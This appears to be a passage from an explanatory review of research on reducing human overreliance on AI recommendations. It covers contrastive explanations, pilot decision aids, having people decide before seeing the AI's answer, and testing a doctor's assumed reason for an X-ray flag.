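Miller, who wrote the survey of explanation research, has proposed an alternative to AI systems that recommend an option and then defend it. As Koon (2025) describes it in *A Beautiful Mind*, the person forms the hypotheses and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. In the X-ray case, the screen would have no flag, but it might list the shadow and the fever as evidence for pneumonia, and an identical shadow on last year's film as evidence for an old scar.

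The doctor can check each item without knowing how the system found it. But the system still determines which evidence she sees, and she can't easily tell what it has left out. Koon's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment on how such a screen affects decisions.

Other designs keep the recommendation but add arguments against it. Palod and colleagues' results for two-sided arguments were encouraging but too uncertain to show whether such arguments reduce overreliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites a fact-checking study in which they did.

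Their own experiment tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably make. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI chose pilates for her, and an ordinary explanation listed everything in its favour. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely choice with a model trained on other people's unaided answers.

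The 628 participants each did five tasks alone, 14 with their group's form of help, and five more alone. The simulated AI was right on 71.4% of the 14 middle tasks. The table gives averages adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help in the middle tasks | Right afterwards, without AI | Right with AI | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
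| Contrast with the likely choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely choice learned more than those who saw ordinary explanations, by 8 percentage points (d = 0.35, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.60), or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. Accuracy with the AI did not improve and overreliance did not fall. Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the AI was wrong, the alternative it was compared with was wrong too. A contrast that included the right answer might do more to reduce overreliance.

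The extra learning also may not have come from anticipating people's thinking. People given a randomly chosen exercise got 41% right afterwards, compared with 47% when their thinking was anticipated, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 after correction). The comparison with no help is even weaker evidence, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from the group without it.

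Participants learned about exercise but not about the system's reasons. To produce a wrong suggestion, the researchers had the AI choose the exercise that laypeople would most likely pick, but the explanation gave fitness reasons for it. The researchers thus built in a mismatch between the stated and actual reasons, and participants accepted more than half of these suggestions.

The participants did not find contrastive explanations more mentally demanding than ordinary ones, though such ratings don't measure how long decisions take. Zhang compared decision times in a flight simulator, where 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport when they could not reach their destination. The pilots used one of four displays: airport data alone, recommendations in an emergency, continuous hints about problems at nearby airports, or both. Pilots with only recommendations decided no faster than those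 with only hints, because they had to spend time checking the recommendations. In one scenario, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided faster, apparently because the recommendation confirmed a plan they had already made.

In another scenario, the AI rated Hanover as the best airport but did not take the heavy traffic there into account. Pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those who saw only the data. Pilots with hints chose it less often than those with recommendations alone, but more often than those with no AI. The scenario was designed to expose this omission, so it doesn't show that pilots are generally better off without AI. With only about eight pilots per display, differences between the designs are hard to estimate precisely.

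### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A simpler change is to have the doctor record her own diagnosis before the flag appears. Zhang and Buçinca and colleagues both cite experiments in which deciding first reduced overreliance, although people disliked it. Li and colleagues note that people may also reject more of the AI's right answers.

This benefit did not appear in the exercise experiment. People who chose first accepted 59% of the wrong suggestions, about the same as everyone else, and felt less competent and less free in their choices. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were unusually persuasive because they gave reasons against the specific choice the person had just made. If so, a hospital that has doctors decide first should be careful about then showing them the tool's arguments against their diagnosis.

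When doctors decide before seeing the recommendation, the hospital can also use their first answer to predict their final one. In the diabetes experiment, all five methods that Li and colleagues tested both ways predicted decisions better, by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points, when people had answered before seeing the recommendation. Different people took part in the two conditions, but a first answer is plausibly a good guide to the final one. Nobody needs to know the system's reasons for this to work, but it doesn't reveal whether the doctor's explanation differs from those reasons, because she records only her diagnosis.

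### Testing the supposed reason

To reveal a mismatch, the hospital could also ask the doctor, before she sees the tool's answer, what would make the tool flag this film. If she says the shadow and the tool does flag the film, she can check her explanation by using software to replace the shadow with clear lung. The flag should disappear if she is right.

The table shows what would happen with three different tools.

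| Version of the film | Tool responds to the shadow | Tool responds to scanner signs | Tool responds to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Shadow removed | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| Scanner signs removed | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Both removed | No flag | No flag | No flag |

The doctor expects the result in the first column. In the invented case, the flag remains after the shadow is removed, so her explanation is wrong. She doesn't yet know what the tool responded to, because the last two columns are the same at this point. To find out, she would have to think of the scanner and remove its signs too. But she already knows enough to stop treating the flag as a second opinion on the shadow. In the earlier example, where half of such patients had only scars, she would order another test instead of treating all 100 patients immediately.

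Edited films can mislead, so where possible the hospital should compare real films of the same patient, taken at about the same time on both kinds of scanner. The check is easier with a language model. A doctor who mentioned a senior colleague's diagnosis in her question can ask again without mentioning it, preferably several times.

Running this check on every film would take too long. Pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues did not want to question an AI's output case by case, and doctors with forty films waiting would probably feel the same. The hospital could instead test the reason doctors most often assume on a random sample of flagged films. If software removed the shadow from 20 of these films and the AI still flagged all of them, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such flags depended on the shadow. It could then share the result with all its doctors.

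Li and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues had people answer first, but neither group asked them what they thought the AI's reason was or tested that reason on an altered case, so their results can't show whether this check would improve decisions. Doctors might ignore a failed prediction, or lose trust in a tool that is still useful on other films.

### How the approaches compare

The doctor can use most of these approaches without knowing the system's reasons. The check on an altered film is different because it tests whether she is wrong about those reasons.

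| Approach | Main result | Does the person need the system's reasons? | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach where the system fails | People learned simple, regular errors but hardly learned irregular ones (Bansal and colleagues) | No, but they help in choosing which groups of cases to describe | Online game |
| Model the person | Predicted 80.0% of decisions with immediate advice, against 76.8% for the best rival (Li and colleagues) | No | Online, with laypeople |
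| Contrast with a likely choice | Better learning (d = 0.35), no change in overreliance (Buçinca and colleagues) | No | Online, with laypeople |
| Continuous hints | Fewer pilots misled than with recommendations alone (Zhang) | No | Flight simulator, with professionals |
| Decide first | Less overreliance in earlier experiments, none in the exercise task (Buçinca and colleagues) | No | Online; also seen in hospital work |
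| Test the supposed reason | No result from these experiments | She starts with a guess, and the test checks it | Worked example only |

The pilot experiment came closest of these studies to measuring an effect on professional work, but it took place in a simulator. Of the approaches in the table, only deciding first has evidence from everyday work, and that evidence is observational. All the radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues followed decided first, but those in two of the three departments rarely weighed the AI's answer against their own.
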